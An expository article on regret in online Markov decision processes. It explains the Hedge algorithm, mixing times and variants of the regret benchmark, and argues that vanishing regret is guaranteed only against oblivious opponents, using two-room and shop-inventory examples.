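# Regret in online Markov decision processes, and why it vanishes only when the environment does not react to the learner

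## Background: decisions with states, and learning judged in hindsight

An online Markov decision process models repeated decisions in which each action affects the situation, or state, that the next decision starts from, and the rewards change over time in a way the learner does not know in advance. Success is usually measured by regret, which is the difference between what the best fixed rule would have earned on the same sequence of changes and what the learner earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks to zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well per step as that rule. Whether a learner can achieve this depends largely on whether the rewards react to what the learner does.

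*Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives the example of a shop manager who decides at the start of each period how many items to order, based on current stock. The stock is the state, and the order is the action. Holding stock costs money, and running out loses sales. The manager may have a decent model of demand, but the item's price and the cost of storage change from period to period for reasons outside the shop.

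The model joins two older problems. One has states but fixed rewards, and the other has changing rewards but no states.

### States, policies and mixing

A Markov decision process (MDP) has S states and A actions, where S and A are finite. A learner who takes action a in state s receives a reward r(s, a), here always between 0 and 1, and moves to state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). "Markov" means that the reward and these probabilities depend on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

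A small example, the two-room MDP, is enough for most purposes. Its states are two rooms, L and R. As its action, the learner chooses which room to be in at the next step. It ends up in that room with probability 0.95 and in the other room otherwise.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions that may use the whole history. A stationary policy uses only the current state, giving each action a in state s a probability π(a | s) that is the same at every step. The two-room MDP has four stationary policies that involve no randomness (always name L, always name R, stay, switch), and an MDP with S states and A actions has A^S such policies. When the rewards are fixed, some stationary policy attains the highest possible long-run average reward, so the best stationary policy is a natural benchmark for a learner.

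Once the learner commits to a stationary policy, its state follows a Markov chain. If P is the chain's transition matrix and the row vector d gives the probability of being in each state now, then dP gives those probabilities one step later. A stationary distribution d_π is one that the chain leaves unchanged, so d_π P = d_π. It is 0.95 on L and 0.05 on R for the policy "always name L", and 0.5 on each for "stay". If the reward is 1 in room L and 0 in room R, the long-run average reward per step is 0.95 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second.

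How quickly does the chain settle? Even-Dar and colleagues assume a number τ ≥ 1, the mixing time, such that for every stationary policy and every pair of starting distributions d and d',

‖dP − d'P‖ ≤ e^(−1/τ) ‖d − d'‖,

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences over all states. Each step shrinks the gap between any two starting points by at least a constant factor. Putting the stationary distribution in place of d' and repeating the step t times gives a distance of at most 2e^(−t/τ) from stationarity, because no two distributions are more than 2 apart to begin with.

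In the two-room MDP, the slowest policies to mix are "stay" and "switch". Under either, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 per step, so τ is about 9.5. A learner who starts in L and tries to stay there is still in L with probability 0.67 after ten steps and 0.503 after fifty. Under "always name L", the probability of being in each room after one step is the same whichever room the learner started in.

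The mixing time τ determines roughly how far ahead a learner has to plan, since every policy's performance comes close to its long-run average within a few multiples of τ. After the learner switches policies, its state still reflects the old policy for roughly τ steps.

### Changing rewards without states

The next setting has no states, and its rewards can change from step to step. At each step t the learner picks one of A actions, and action a gives a reward r_t(a), again between 0 and 1. The learner then sees the rewards of all A actions, including those it did not take (full information). We make no assumptions about how the rewards are generated.

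Researchers call this prediction with expert advice, or the experts problem, because the actions can stand for advisers. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, illustrate it with an investor who must predict each morning whether a stock will rise or fall, after hearing a panel of experts who may or may not know what they are talking about. The investor wants to do nearly as well as the best expert on the panel, without knowing until the end who that was. With a_t for the action taken at step t, regret after T steps is

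max over a of Σ r_t(a) − E[ Σ r_t(a_t) ],

the best single action's total minus the learner's expected total.

Regret compares the learner with the best single action because no learner can be guaranteed to come close to the total reward of the best action at every step. Suppose a fair coin decides at each step which of two actions gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Over T steps, every learner has an expected total of T/2, while choosing the best action at every step would give T. The better of the two single actions exceeds T/2 by only about 0.4√T on average. Every learner's expected regret in this example is therefore about 0.4√T, so no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √T.

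The obvious method is to follow the leader, that is, to take whichever action has the highest total so far. It fails badly. In a variant of an example from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the first action pays ½ at step one and the second pays nothing. From then on they take turns paying 1, starting with the second. The leader is always the action that is about to pay nothing. Each action earns about T/2, and the follower earns at most ½ in total. Any learner without randomness has the same weakness, since an opponent who can work out its next choice can put a zero there and a one everywhere else. (The opponent here is just whatever sets the rewards. It need not be hostile, or even an agent.)

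So the learner has to randomise. The Hedge algorithm, a close relative of the older weighted majority algorithm, does this with one weight per action:

1. Give every action weight 1.
2. At each step, draw an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the rewards, multiply the weight of each action a by e^(η r_t(a)), where η > 0 is a learning rate.

With two actions and η = 0.5, three steps might go like this:

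| Step | Probability of action 1 | Rewards of actions 1 and 2 | Expected reward | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.65 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1 and 0 | 0.62 | 2.72 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0 and 1 | 0.27 | 2.72 and 1.65 |

The learner's expected total reward is 1.39 and action 1 earns 2, so the regret is 0.61. After the third step, the probability of action 1 drops back to 0.62. Hedge gives more probability to actions that have earned more so far, but never puts all of it on one action.

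The proof that this works is short, and one feature of it matters a good deal later. Let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at A, and let q_t be the learner's probabilities at step t. During that step W grows by the factor Σ q_t(a) e^(η r_t(a)). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, caps this factor at exp(η q_t·r_t + η²/8), where q_t·r_t is the learner's expected reward for the step. After T steps, then, ln W is at most ln A + η Σ q_t·r_t + η²T/8. But W is also at least the weight of the best action alone, whose logarithm is η times that action's total reward. Comparing the two and dividing by η gives

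regret ≤ (ln A)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln A / T) makes the right-hand side √(T ln A / 2), which is of order √(T log A). With two actions and 10,000 steps, the bound is 59, or 0.006 per step. With a thousand actions, it is only 186. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that when A and T are large, no learner can improve on this bound in general, even by a constant factor. They also show that a learner who does not know T can decrease η over time and still have its regret per step vanish.

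The argument requires only that each reward vector r_t lie between 0 and 1, and it does not depend on where the vectors came from. Arora and colleagues point out that whoever sets the rewards may even know the probabilities from which the learner is about to draw.

### Why watching the learner does not help

An oblivious opponent fixes the whole sequence of reward vectors without regard to the learner's actions, while an adaptive opponent may look at the learner's past actions before setting the next vector. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider the oblivious model realistic for weather, since the forecast does not change the rain, but not for the stock market.

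In the experts problem, an opponent gains no advantage from adapting, because of the order of events within a step. The past reward vectors determine the learner's probabilities q_t. The opponent sets r_t, and then the learner draws a_t from q_t and receives r_t(a_t). The opponent may know q_t exactly, but it cannot know the draw, so the learner's expected reward for the step is q_t·r_t whatever the opponent has seen. Once r_t is set, the reward depends only on the current action, not on earlier draws. Hedge also computes q_t from past reward vectors, not from its own past draws.

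Suppose an opponent tries to exploit Hedge by giving reward 0 to the action the learner took at the previous step and reward 1 to the other. While Hedge's probabilities are near one half, a fresh draw picks the rewarded action about half the time, and each fixed action is also rewarded about half the time, so the opponent gains nothing by punishing the previous action. If Hedge starts to favour action 1, this rule rewards action 2 more often, and the weights drift back.

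Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi turn this into a general reduction. If a learner's probabilities depend only on past reward vectors, and its expected regret is at most B on every fixed sequence, then against any adaptive opponent, Σ r_t(a) − Σ q_t·r_t is at most B for every action a. To see why, consider two steps, and call r_t(a) − q_t·r_t the shortfall at step t. The shortfall at step one depends on r_1, and the shortfall at step two depends on r_2 and, through q_2, on r_1. Neither depends on which action the learner drew at step one, so an opponent that sees that draw before choosing r_2 cannot cause a larger total shortfall than one that commits to both vectors beforehand. The same argument works for any number of steps.

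The remaining uncertainty comes from the random draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's actual total falls short of Σ q_t·r_t by no more than √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). This limit is about 152 for 10,000 steps and δ = 1%, and it is of the same order in T as the regret bound.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) restate the reduction in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* and explain that the learner's probabilities depend only on the opponent's own past choices. Any opponent already knows these choices, so it learns nothing new about what comes next from seeing the learner's past play.

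The condition on the learner matters, though. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) studies a learner that adds random noise to each action's record and then follows the leader. If the learner draws the noise only once, at the start, its expected regret against an oblivious opponent is the same as if it drew fresh noise at every step. But an adaptive opponent can gradually infer the noise from the learner's choices and use it to inflict a large loss. Fresh noise at every step prevents this, and Hutter and Poland prove that the two kinds of opponent are then equivalent. They also warn that the equivalence needs full information. Under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the reward it received, past draws determine what it has observed and so influence its later probabilities. Bounds against adaptive opponents then need a separate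 argument.

*Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) gives a way to meet the condition under full information, starting from any randomised learner that works against oblivious opponents. The method runs T independent copies of the learner on the same history and follows copy t at step t. The opponent has not seen copy t act before then, so its earlier moves cannot have depended on that copy's random choices. The converted learner keeps the original bound on expected regret.

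Regret here is measured on the rewards that actually occurred. An adaptive opponent might have set different rewards for a player who always chose the same action, and the guarantee does not cover how well that player would have done.

### Putting the experts problem inside an MDP

In the experts problem, the rewards change over time but earlier actions don't affect later rounds, whereas in an ordinary MDP, earlier actions affect later states but the reward function is fixed. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour combined changing rewards with states in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004), and developed the work further in their 2009 article. They kept the transition probabilities fixed and known, and let the reward function r_t(s, a) change arbitrarily from step to step. The learner sees the whole reward function after each step, and the benchmark is the best stationary policy in hindsight.

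One could run Hedge with every deterministic stationary policy as an expert. For a shop with 100 possible stock levels and ten possible order sizes, that makes 10^100 experts. The regret bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, ln(A^S) = S ln A, but no computer could store that many weights. Even-Dar and colleagues wanted an efficient method with a regret bound in which the number of states does not appear.

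The other, more fundamental obstacle is that Hedge's guarantee assumes a learner who switches to an expert collects that expert's reward at once, which is false in the shop. Suppose the item's price jumps on Monday. A policy of keeping the shelves full would have earned well that day, because it would have filled them the week before. A manager who adopts the policy on Monday morning can sell only the stock left from last week's orders at Monday's price. The mixing time τ measures how long this discrepancy lasts. After a few multiples of τ, the stock depends little on the earlier policy, so a learner that changes its policy slowly enough may lose little from the delay.

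Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, studied nearly the same model and examined which of its assumptions a learner needs. They found that once there are states, every learner needs the assumption that the opponent is oblivious, even though the experts problem suggests that it is only a convenience.

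## What expected regret measures when the rewards change

The finding of Yu and colleagues concerns regret, so it matters exactly what regret means once there are states. Neu, György and colleagues, in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, give a standard definition. Let r_1, …, r_T be the reward functions that occurred over T steps, and let s_t and a_t be the learner's state and action at step t. The regret is

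R_T = sup over π of E[ Σ r_t(s_t^π, a_t^π) ] − E[ Σ r_t(s_t, a_t) ].

The first term is the expected total reward of the best stationary policy π, which one can identify only after all the reward functions are known. "Sup", the supremum, is in effect a maximum. The second term is the learner's expected total reward. In the first term, s_t^π and a_t^π are the state and action at step t of someone who has followed π since the first step, from the learner's starting state.

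The two-room MDP, with its 5% chance of slipping into the room not named, shows the size of these terms. Suppose the reward depends only on the room, and at each step exactly one room pays 1 while the other pays 0. Over 1,000 steps, room L pays on 600 and room R on the other 400, in an order that does not depend on the learner. Someone who always names L is in L 95% of the time and so earns

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59

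per step. Always naming R earns 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.41. A learner who flips a fair coin to decide which room to name is in each room half the time, whatever the slips, and earns 0.50. The best policy is to always name L, so the coin-flipper's regret over the 1,000 steps is about 590 − 500 = 90.

Some papers report this total, and others divide it by T. The coin-flipper's regret is 0.09 per step after 1,000 steps and, if L continues to earn a reward on 60% of steps, still 0.09 after a million, so its total regret is linear in T. If L's rewarded steps come at an even rate, a learner who flips coins for 100 steps and then always names L has a total regret that stops growing at about 9, which is 0.009 per step after 1,000 steps and 0.0009 after 10,000. Regret can also be sublinear while the total keeps growing, as Hedge's bound of order √T shows.

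Regret can also be negative. Suppose L gives reward on the first 600 steps and R on the last 400. Always naming L still earns about 590, but a learner who names L and switches to R after step 600 earns about 950, so its regret is about −360. A low-regret guarantee ensures only that this learner earns about 590, even though much more was available.

### The comparison policy visits its own states

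In the experts problem, a learner who sees the reward vector for a step can read off what a different action would have earned. It can't do this when there are states, because under a different policy it would usually have been in a different state.

In the two-room example, the reward depends on the room and not on the action. If we evaluated each policy π at the states the learner visited, every π would earn exactly what the learner earned, so every learner, including the coin-flipper, would have zero regret. The 90 units of regret appear only when π follows its own path through the rooms.

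Published formulas sometimes leave unclear whose states are used to compute the comparison policy's loss. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and Zhou, 2022) uses the same symbol for the state in the comparison policy's loss as in the learner's. Taken literally, this would give the zero regret just described. But the paper's proofs compare occupancy measures, the probabilities that each policy visits each state-action pair, so they use the comparison policy's own states.

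### The rewards stay frozen

The definition recomputes the states for each comparison policy π but keeps the list of rewards r_1, …, r_T exactly as it occurred. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, state this convention beside their regret formula, saying that the adversary supplies the sequences of rewards and transitions and that the comparison policy's path does not influence them.

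So the comparison combines the states π would have visited with the reward function that actually applied at each step. In many problems this is harmless. Neu and colleagues describe an environment with two parts, a state s_t that the learner's actions affect and a variable y_t that changes independently of them. The reward is r(s_t, a_t, y_t). In the shop example, s_t is the stock and y_t might be the market price. If the manager had ordered more in March, the April price would have been the same. Replaying another ordering policy on the year's actual prices therefore gives what that policy would have earned, on average over the randomness in demand.

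Now suppose a rival across the street cuts prices whenever the manager stocks up, and the manager has to match the cuts. The manager keeps little stock all year and sells ten items a week at a price of 10, earning 100. With full shelves, the shop would sell twenty a week. Regret is calculated with the price held at 10, so full shelves count as earning 200 a week, and the manager's regret is at least 100 a week. But if the manager had filled the shelves, the rival would have pushed the price down to, say, 4, and the shop would have earned only 80 a week. The manager therefore has large regret for not adopting a policy that would have made the shop worse off.

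Expected regret has the same formula whether or not the opponent reacts to the learner, but it measures what the learner could have gained by acting differently only when the opponent does not react. A reacting opponent sets the rewards based on the learner's states, and ordinary regret then evaluates the comparison policy on those same rewards, even though that policy visits different states. Policy regret, which *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses, instead credits each policy with the rewards the opponent would have set in response to it.

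### Why the formula uses expectations

The total reward depends on chance, through the slips between rooms and any randomness in the two policies. Even-Dar and colleagues give two reasons for averaging over this randomness. First, the comparison policy never ran, so it has a distribution over paths rather than a single path whose rewards could be added up. Second, they say that using a specific trajectory for the learner "makes the adversary too powerful". An adversary that could fit the rewards to the learner's actual path could put a zero wherever the learner went.

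The order of "sup" and "E" in the formula also matters. Because "sup" comes first, we choose π knowing the rewards but not the slips. If "E" came first, we could choose a different policy for each pattern of slips, and the benchmark would include reward that can only be earned by knowing the slips in advance.

Yu and colleagues average over the comparison policy's path but subtract the reward the learner actually received, so their regret is random. The coin-flipper's room at each step is an independent fair draw, so the total reward over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 16, and the realised regret usually lies between 60 and 120, around its mean of 90. The standard deviation grows only like √T, so per step it falls from 0.016 after 1,000 steps to 0.0016 after 100,000. Realised and expected regret per step therefore converge in this example against an oblivious opponent, and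 Yu and colleagues can set the more demanding goal that realised regret per step tends to zero with probability one.

### Three versions of the benchmark

The formula keeps track of the order in which the rewards came. That makes it awkward to work with, because a policy's reward at step t depends on how its state distribution at that moment lines up with r_t. Yu and colleagues therefore define two simpler versions alongside it. Both use the average reward function,

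r̂(s, a) = (1/T) Σ r_t(s, a),

which records how much each state-action pair paid on average but not when. In the two-room case, r̂ is 0.6 for room L and 0.4 for room R. The versions differ only in how they compute the comparison policy's reward.

| Version | Reward function at step t | Distribution of the policy's state at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | r_t, in its actual order | the one the policy reaches from the actual start |
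| Steady-state | the average r̂ | the policy's stationary distribution d_π |
| Empirical-frequency | the average r̂ | the one the policy reaches from the actual start |

The worst-case version is the definition at the start of this section divided by T, apart from the averaging on the learner's side. The empirical-frequency version compares the learner with someone who knew in advance how often each reward function would occur, but not their order.

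When policies mix, the three versions are nearly equal. After t − 1 moves, the state distribution of a fixed policy π is within 2e^(−(t−1)/τ) of d_π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy's expected reward at step t is within the same distance of what it would be under d_π. Neu and colleagues add up these differences over all steps and get at most 2τ + 2, however long the run. Under d_π, each state-action pair has the same weight at every step, so summing the weighted rewards r_t over all steps gives T times the weighted sum of r̂, regardless of the order of the rewards. The worst-case and steady-state totals of π are therefore within 2τ + 2 of each other. The same argument with r̂ in place of r_t covers the empirical-frequency version.

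Yu and colleagues define the mixing time a little more loosely. Their lemma shows that the worst-case and empirical-frequency regrets are each within 2eτ/T of the steady-state regret per step. It holds for any learning algorithm, because the learner's own reward is the same in all three versions and cancels. For the two rooms, where τ is about 9.5, this bound is 0.052 per step over 1,000 steps, compared with 0.021 from Neu and colleagues. The lemma assumes an oblivious opponent, but once the reward list is fixed, the calculation above holds however the list was produced, so a learner with large regret under one version also has large regret under the others.

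In the two-room example, the gap is widest when the rooms take turns paying. Room L pays on odd steps, R pays on even steps, and the learner starts in L. Each room pays on half the steps, so over 1,000 steps every policy earns 500 in the steady-state and empirical-frequency versions. But under the policy "switch", which always names the other room, the learner's position initially matches the payments. At step t the learner is in the paying room with probability ½ + ½ × 0.9^(t−1), so the policy's expected total is 505. Almost all of the extra 5 comes from the first fifty steps. By then there have usually been a couple of slips, and the learner is about as likely to be in the wrong room as in the paying one.

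If the slip probability is p instead of 0.05, the extra reward over a long run is 1/(4p), which is 25 when p is 1% and 250 when p is 0.1%. With no slips, someone who follows "switch" never falls out of time and earns 1 at every step.

That limiting case is essentially an example from Yu and colleagues. Their MDP has two states, and the learner switches between them at every step, whatever action it takes. Counting from step 0, state 1 gives a reward of 1 at even steps and state 2 gives a reward of 1 at odd steps. A learner that starts in state 1 receives a reward at every step, and one that starts in state 2 never receives any. Each state's reward averages ½ over time, so the steady-state and empirical-frequency benchmarks are both ½ per step. Against either benchmark, the first learner's regret is −½ per step and the second's is +½, and neither figure shrinks with time.

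The worst-case regret is zero for both learners, because the comparison policy starts in the same state and makes the same moves. This is sensible, since the learner's choices made no difference. The other two versions give the wrong answer because the chain's state distribution always depends on where it started. Yu and colleagues exclude such periodic MDPs by assuming mixing, and use the steady-state version in their proofs because it is the simplest.

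### Why the benchmark is a stationary policy

Neu and colleagues compare the learner with a policy that depends only on the state. They justify this by arguing that the model's states and transition probabilities should include any regularity in the environment that one can describe, leaving out only what nobody knows how to model.

The steady-state version gives a mathematical reason to consider only stationary policies. Its benchmark is the highest long-run average reward in an ordinary MDP with the fixed reward function r̂, and some deterministic stationary policy achieves it. Standard methods can find such a policy without searching through all A^S of them.

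A randomised policy can have a higher expected total over T steps than any deterministic one, although Neu and colleagues also remark that deterministic policies are enough as a reference for this total. Suppose the learner starts in L, L gives a reward at step 2, R gives a reward at step 3, and there are no other rewards. It would be best to stay in L for one step and then leave, but a deterministic stationary policy has to name the same room both times. The best of the four deterministic policies is "stay", with an expected total of 1.045. A policy that flips a coin in L and always names R in R has an expected total of 1.225. Under mixing, every policy's total is within 2τ + 2 of its steady-state value, so randomising adds at most 4τ + 4 over the whole run and does not affect whether regret per step vanishes.

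Much recent work divides time into K episodes of H steps each, with every episode beginning in the same state. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, use this form. Write V_k(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in episode k, and π_k for the policy the learner uses in that episode. The regret, in terms of rewards, is

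max over π of Σ V_k(π) − Σ V_k(π_k),

where both sums run over the K episodes. The usual comparison class is the set of Markov policies, whose action may depend on the current state and on the step within the episode, but not on the number of the episode. The learner and the comparison policy return to a common starting point every H steps. As long as the transition probabilities are fixed, π visits each state-action pair with the same probabilities in every episode. The order of the episodes then drops out exactly, with no error term for mixing.

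Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the transitions are fixed, the best Markov policy does as well as any policy that remembers earlier states of the episode, because the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with the average loss. Memory can help when the transitions change as well. In their example, five episodes alternate between two sets of transition probabilities. The best Markov policy has an average loss of 2/5, while a policy with memory has zero loss because an early state in each episode reveals which set is in force.

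Dynamic regret uses a stronger benchmark, a sequence of policies that may change from step to step. Zhao and colleagues allow any such sequence, even one chosen with full knowledge of the losses, so ordinary regret is the special case in which the policy never changes. In the two rooms, someone who always named the room about to pay would earn 0.95 per step. If a new 60/40 draw picks the paying room at each step, no learner can expect more than 0.59, so every learner's expected dynamic regret against that sequence is at least 0.36 per step. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on how much the comparison policies, or the environment, change over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a limit on the environment's change a "variational budget".

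Yu and colleagues also consider a benchmark between the two, the best sequence of policies with at most a fixed number of switches. They show that regret per step against it still vanishes when the opponent is oblivious and policies mix. When L yields reward on the first 600 steps and R on the last 400, allowing one switch raises the benchmark from about 590 to about 950.

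## Oblivious and adaptive opponents, defined exactly

The guarantees of Yu and colleagues hold against an oblivious opponent, one whose choices do not depend on the states the learner visits or the actions it takes. The opponent may know the learner's algorithm and, under full information, even the probabilities with which the learner is about to act, but it cannot use the outcomes of the random draws that determine the learner's actions and states.

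### The order of moves

In the model of Yu and colleagues, each step goes like this:

1. The opponent chooses the reward function r_t.
2. The learner sees its current state s_t.
3. The learner chooses an action a_t.
4. The learner receives r_t(s_t, a_t) and, under full information, sees the whole of r_t.
5. Chance picks the next state, using the probabilities P(· | s_t, a_t).

An adaptive opponent in this model can base r_t on the states and actions up to step t − 1, but not on s_t. In other papers, it can use s_t too. In *Relax but stay in control* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2018), the learner and the environment move simultaneously, and an adaptive environment can base its choice on every state up to the present one and every past action. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) describes an opponent with the same information.

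Seeing the state s_t often gives an opponent only a small advantage over knowing the learner's past actions. In the two-room MDP, an opponent that knows which room the learner named at step t − 1 can predict s_t correctly 95% of the time, so seeing s_t would help only on the 5% of steps when the learner slips. There is no advantage for an oblivious opponent, because it uses neither the actions nor the state.

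In all of these models, the opponent chooses r_t without seeing a_t. If it could see a_t first, randomising would no longer protect the learner, and no algorithm could guarantee sublinear regret even in the experts problem.

### What the opponent's choice may depend on

The table lists opponents by how much information they can use, from least to most. In each example, one room gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.

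| What r_t may depend on | Example in the two-room MDP | Oblivious? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the opponent fixes the sequence in advance | L pays on odd steps and R on even steps | Yes |
| Chance that the learner does not affect | A coin toss picks the paying room | Yes |
| The learner's algorithm and current policy | The room where the learner is less likely to be pays | Yes, if the learner computes its policy from past rewards alone |
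| States and actions from some steps ago | The room the learner was not in ten steps ago pays | No |
| All past actions, and perhaps the current state | The room the learner did not just name pays | No |

An opponent that sees the trajectory only after a delay is still adaptive, but if the delay is long compared with the mixing time, the information is almost useless. Under any stationary policy in the two-room MDP, knowing which room the learner was in fifty steps ago barely helps predict where it is now.

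Some papers limit the opponent's memory instead. In *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018), an opponent has memory m if the loss at each step depends only on the learner's m + 1 most recent actions. An oblivious opponent has memory 0 because the loss depends only on the current action. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* defines an opponent with memory m as one whose reply depends on the last m policies the learner used.

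Whether an opponent counts as oblivious can also depend on what the model includes in the state. Suppose an opponent in an experts problem fixes all the losses in advance, but the learner incurs a penalty whenever it changes its action. Without states, this opponent has memory 1, because the loss plus the penalty depends on the previous action. If the state includes the previous action, the penalty becomes part of r_t(s, a), and the opponent is oblivious because it has fixed the whole sequence of reward functions in advance. Yu and colleagues similarly model a learner that needs several steps to switch actions by adding a state variable for the action it is switching to and the time remaining.

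The same approach can work for a rival whose reactions are known. If a competing shop always matches last week's price, its price can go into the state, and the problem no longer has an adaptive opponent. Neu and colleagues similarly put everything they can model into the controlled part of the environment. The approach does not help when nobody knows how the rival will react.

### The formal assumption

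Yu and colleagues assume that the opponent fixes deterministic reward functions in advance. They remark that their results also hold for random rewards if the opponent draws them at each step independently of the learner's past states and actions.

The proofs need this assumption in order to separate the reward function from the learner's position:

E[ r_t(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ r_t(s, a) · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

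where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The right-hand side treats r_t as a fixed list of numbers and averages it over the places where the learner might be. If the opponent draws r_t independently of the learner's position, the same equation holds with the average of r_t(s, a) in place of r_t(s, a).

The equation fails when the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose the learner is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and the opponent observes s_t and places a reward of 1 in the other room. The learner then receives 0 at every step. But each room contains the reward half the time and the learner is in each room half the time, so treating the two locations as independent gives an expected reward of ½.

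Rivera Cardoso and colleagues allow an opponent that sees the current state, but their proof computes the learner's expected reward by averaging r_t over the learner's state distribution. That step is valid for an oblivious opponent but not for the one they describe. The proof therefore supports their regret bound only for oblivious opponents. Read this way, the bound no longer appears to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that no learner can guarantee vanishing regret unless the opponent is oblivious.

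Unlike a coin toss, the weather can be correlated with the learner's position, even though the learner has no influence on it. Rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, and a learner who sees today's rain may move indoors. Tomorrow's weather is then not independent of the learner's history in the literal sense of the remark. But we can imagine that chance draws the weather for all T days before the first step and reveals it one day at a time. Given that sequence, the rewards are fixed, so a regret bound for fixed sequences applies. Since the bound holds for every sequence that chance might have drawn, it also holds on average.

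The exact requirement is that the reward sequence be independent of the random draws that produce the trajectory, which are the learner's draws of its actions and the environment's draws of the next state.

### Why knowing the policy gives no advantage

Even-Dar and colleagues define an algorithm as a rule that takes the current state and the past reward functions r_1, …, r_(t−1) and gives a probability for each action. So the learner's policy at step t, π_t, depends on past rewards and on nothing else. Now let the opponent know the algorithm and see π_t before it chooses r_t, but hide the learner's states and actions from it. If the opponent follows some deterministic rule, the game unfolds as follows:

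1. The algorithm determines π_1, since there are no past rewards yet.
2. The opponent's rule and π_1 determine r_1.
3. The algorithm and r_1 determine π_2.
4. The opponent's rule, together with π_1, π_2 and r_1, determines r_2, and so on up to r_T.

No step of the opponent's calculation uses the learner's random draws or the slips between rooms, so anyone who knew the learner's and the opponent's rules could write down the entire reward sequence before the game began. The opponent therefore produces one fixed sequence, and the bound of Even-Dar and colleagues covers it because they define regret as a maximum over all fixed sequences. If the opponent also makes its own random draws, it picks a fixed sequence at random, and the bound holds for each sequence it could pick.

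In the two-room MDP, such an opponent can work out the probability that the learner is in L at each step and put the reward in the less likely room, so the learner earns at most ½ per step on average. But regret also depends on how much the best fixed policy earns. If the reward were in L on 60% of the steps, the learner's regret would be at least 0.09 per step, like the coin-flipper's. A learner with sublinear regret on every fixed sequence can't have regret that large over a long run, so the opponent must end up putting the reward in each room about equally often. With 10,000 steps and a regret bound of 450, the reward is in L on roughly 4,500 to 5,500 of them, and the best fixed policy earns at most 0.545 per step.

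*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to build a difficult opponent for a forecaster who predicts yes-or-no events. Before play starts, the opponent simulates the whole game, replacing the forecaster's random predictions with their expected values. It then reveals the simulated outcomes one at a time, regardless of the forecaster's actual predictions. The opponent knows the forecaster's full algorithm but is still oblivious, because it doesn't use the forecaster's random draws. The opponent also randomises, but if the average error over its possible sequences is large, at least one fixed sequence must cause a large error.

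The equivalence also clarifies some confusing descriptions in the literature. For example, *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) describes the adversary as responding to the learner's chosen policy, then assumes that the adversary is oblivious. Under full information, both statements can hold if the learner computes its policy only from what the adversary has already revealed.

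In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*, Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2021) study what they call a non-oblivious opponent, which is itself a no-regret learner and reacts to the learner's past policies. When the learner uses Even-Dar and colleagues' algorithm, its policies depend only on past reward functions, so the ordinary regret bound still holds against this opponent. The opponent's reaction does matter for policy regret, which Dinh and colleagues want to bound.

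Guan and colleagues show that when a learner has full information and the opponent is oblivious, the learner can achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret using only the current state and the past reward functions. It does not need its own past states and actions.

In the experts problem, the same condition on the learner protects it even against an opponent that sees past actions, as *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) proves for follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithms. When the problem has states, the condition protects the learner only against an opponent that knows its policy but not its earlier draws. Those draws affect the current state, so an opponent that sees them knows more about where the learner is than it could infer from the policy alone.

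### Why bandit feedback weakens the argument

Under bandit feedback, the learner's next policy depends on which rooms it has visited. Suppose that at some step room L gives a reward of 1 and room R gives 0, and the learner is equally likely to be in either. Suppose also that it raises its probability of naming L after seeing a 1 and keeps its policy unchanged after seeing a 0. An opponent that sees the next policy can then tell which room the learner was in.

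Under full information this would not happen, because the learner would see that L gave a reward and R didn't, and it would change its policy in the same way in either room.

An opponent that sees the current policy under bandit feedback may also learn about the trajectory, so its later rewards can depend on the learner's draws. The game then no longer reduces to one fixed sequence, and a bound that holds on every fixed sequence does not cover this opponent. A learner with full information has the same problem if it chooses to base its policy on its own past states or actions.

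An opponent that knows only the algorithm is still oblivious under bandit feedback. It can work out how likely each future policy is, but not which one the learner will have. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, for example, the opponent chooses all losses and transition probabilities in advance, given the learner's algorithm, and the learner sees only the losses of the state-action pairs it visits. An oblivious opponent may therefore know the algorithm, whether the learner gets full information or bandit feedback.

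### Which opponents are oblivious in practice

For the shop manager, the weather is oblivious. It may affect sales and follow patterns the manager does not understand, but it does not depend on the stock.

Prices in a large market are approximately oblivious for a small shop. The assumption can still hold if a shop's order raises the price of that order, since r_t(s, a) can include the immediate effect of ordering the amount a. It fails when today's order changes tomorrow's prices.

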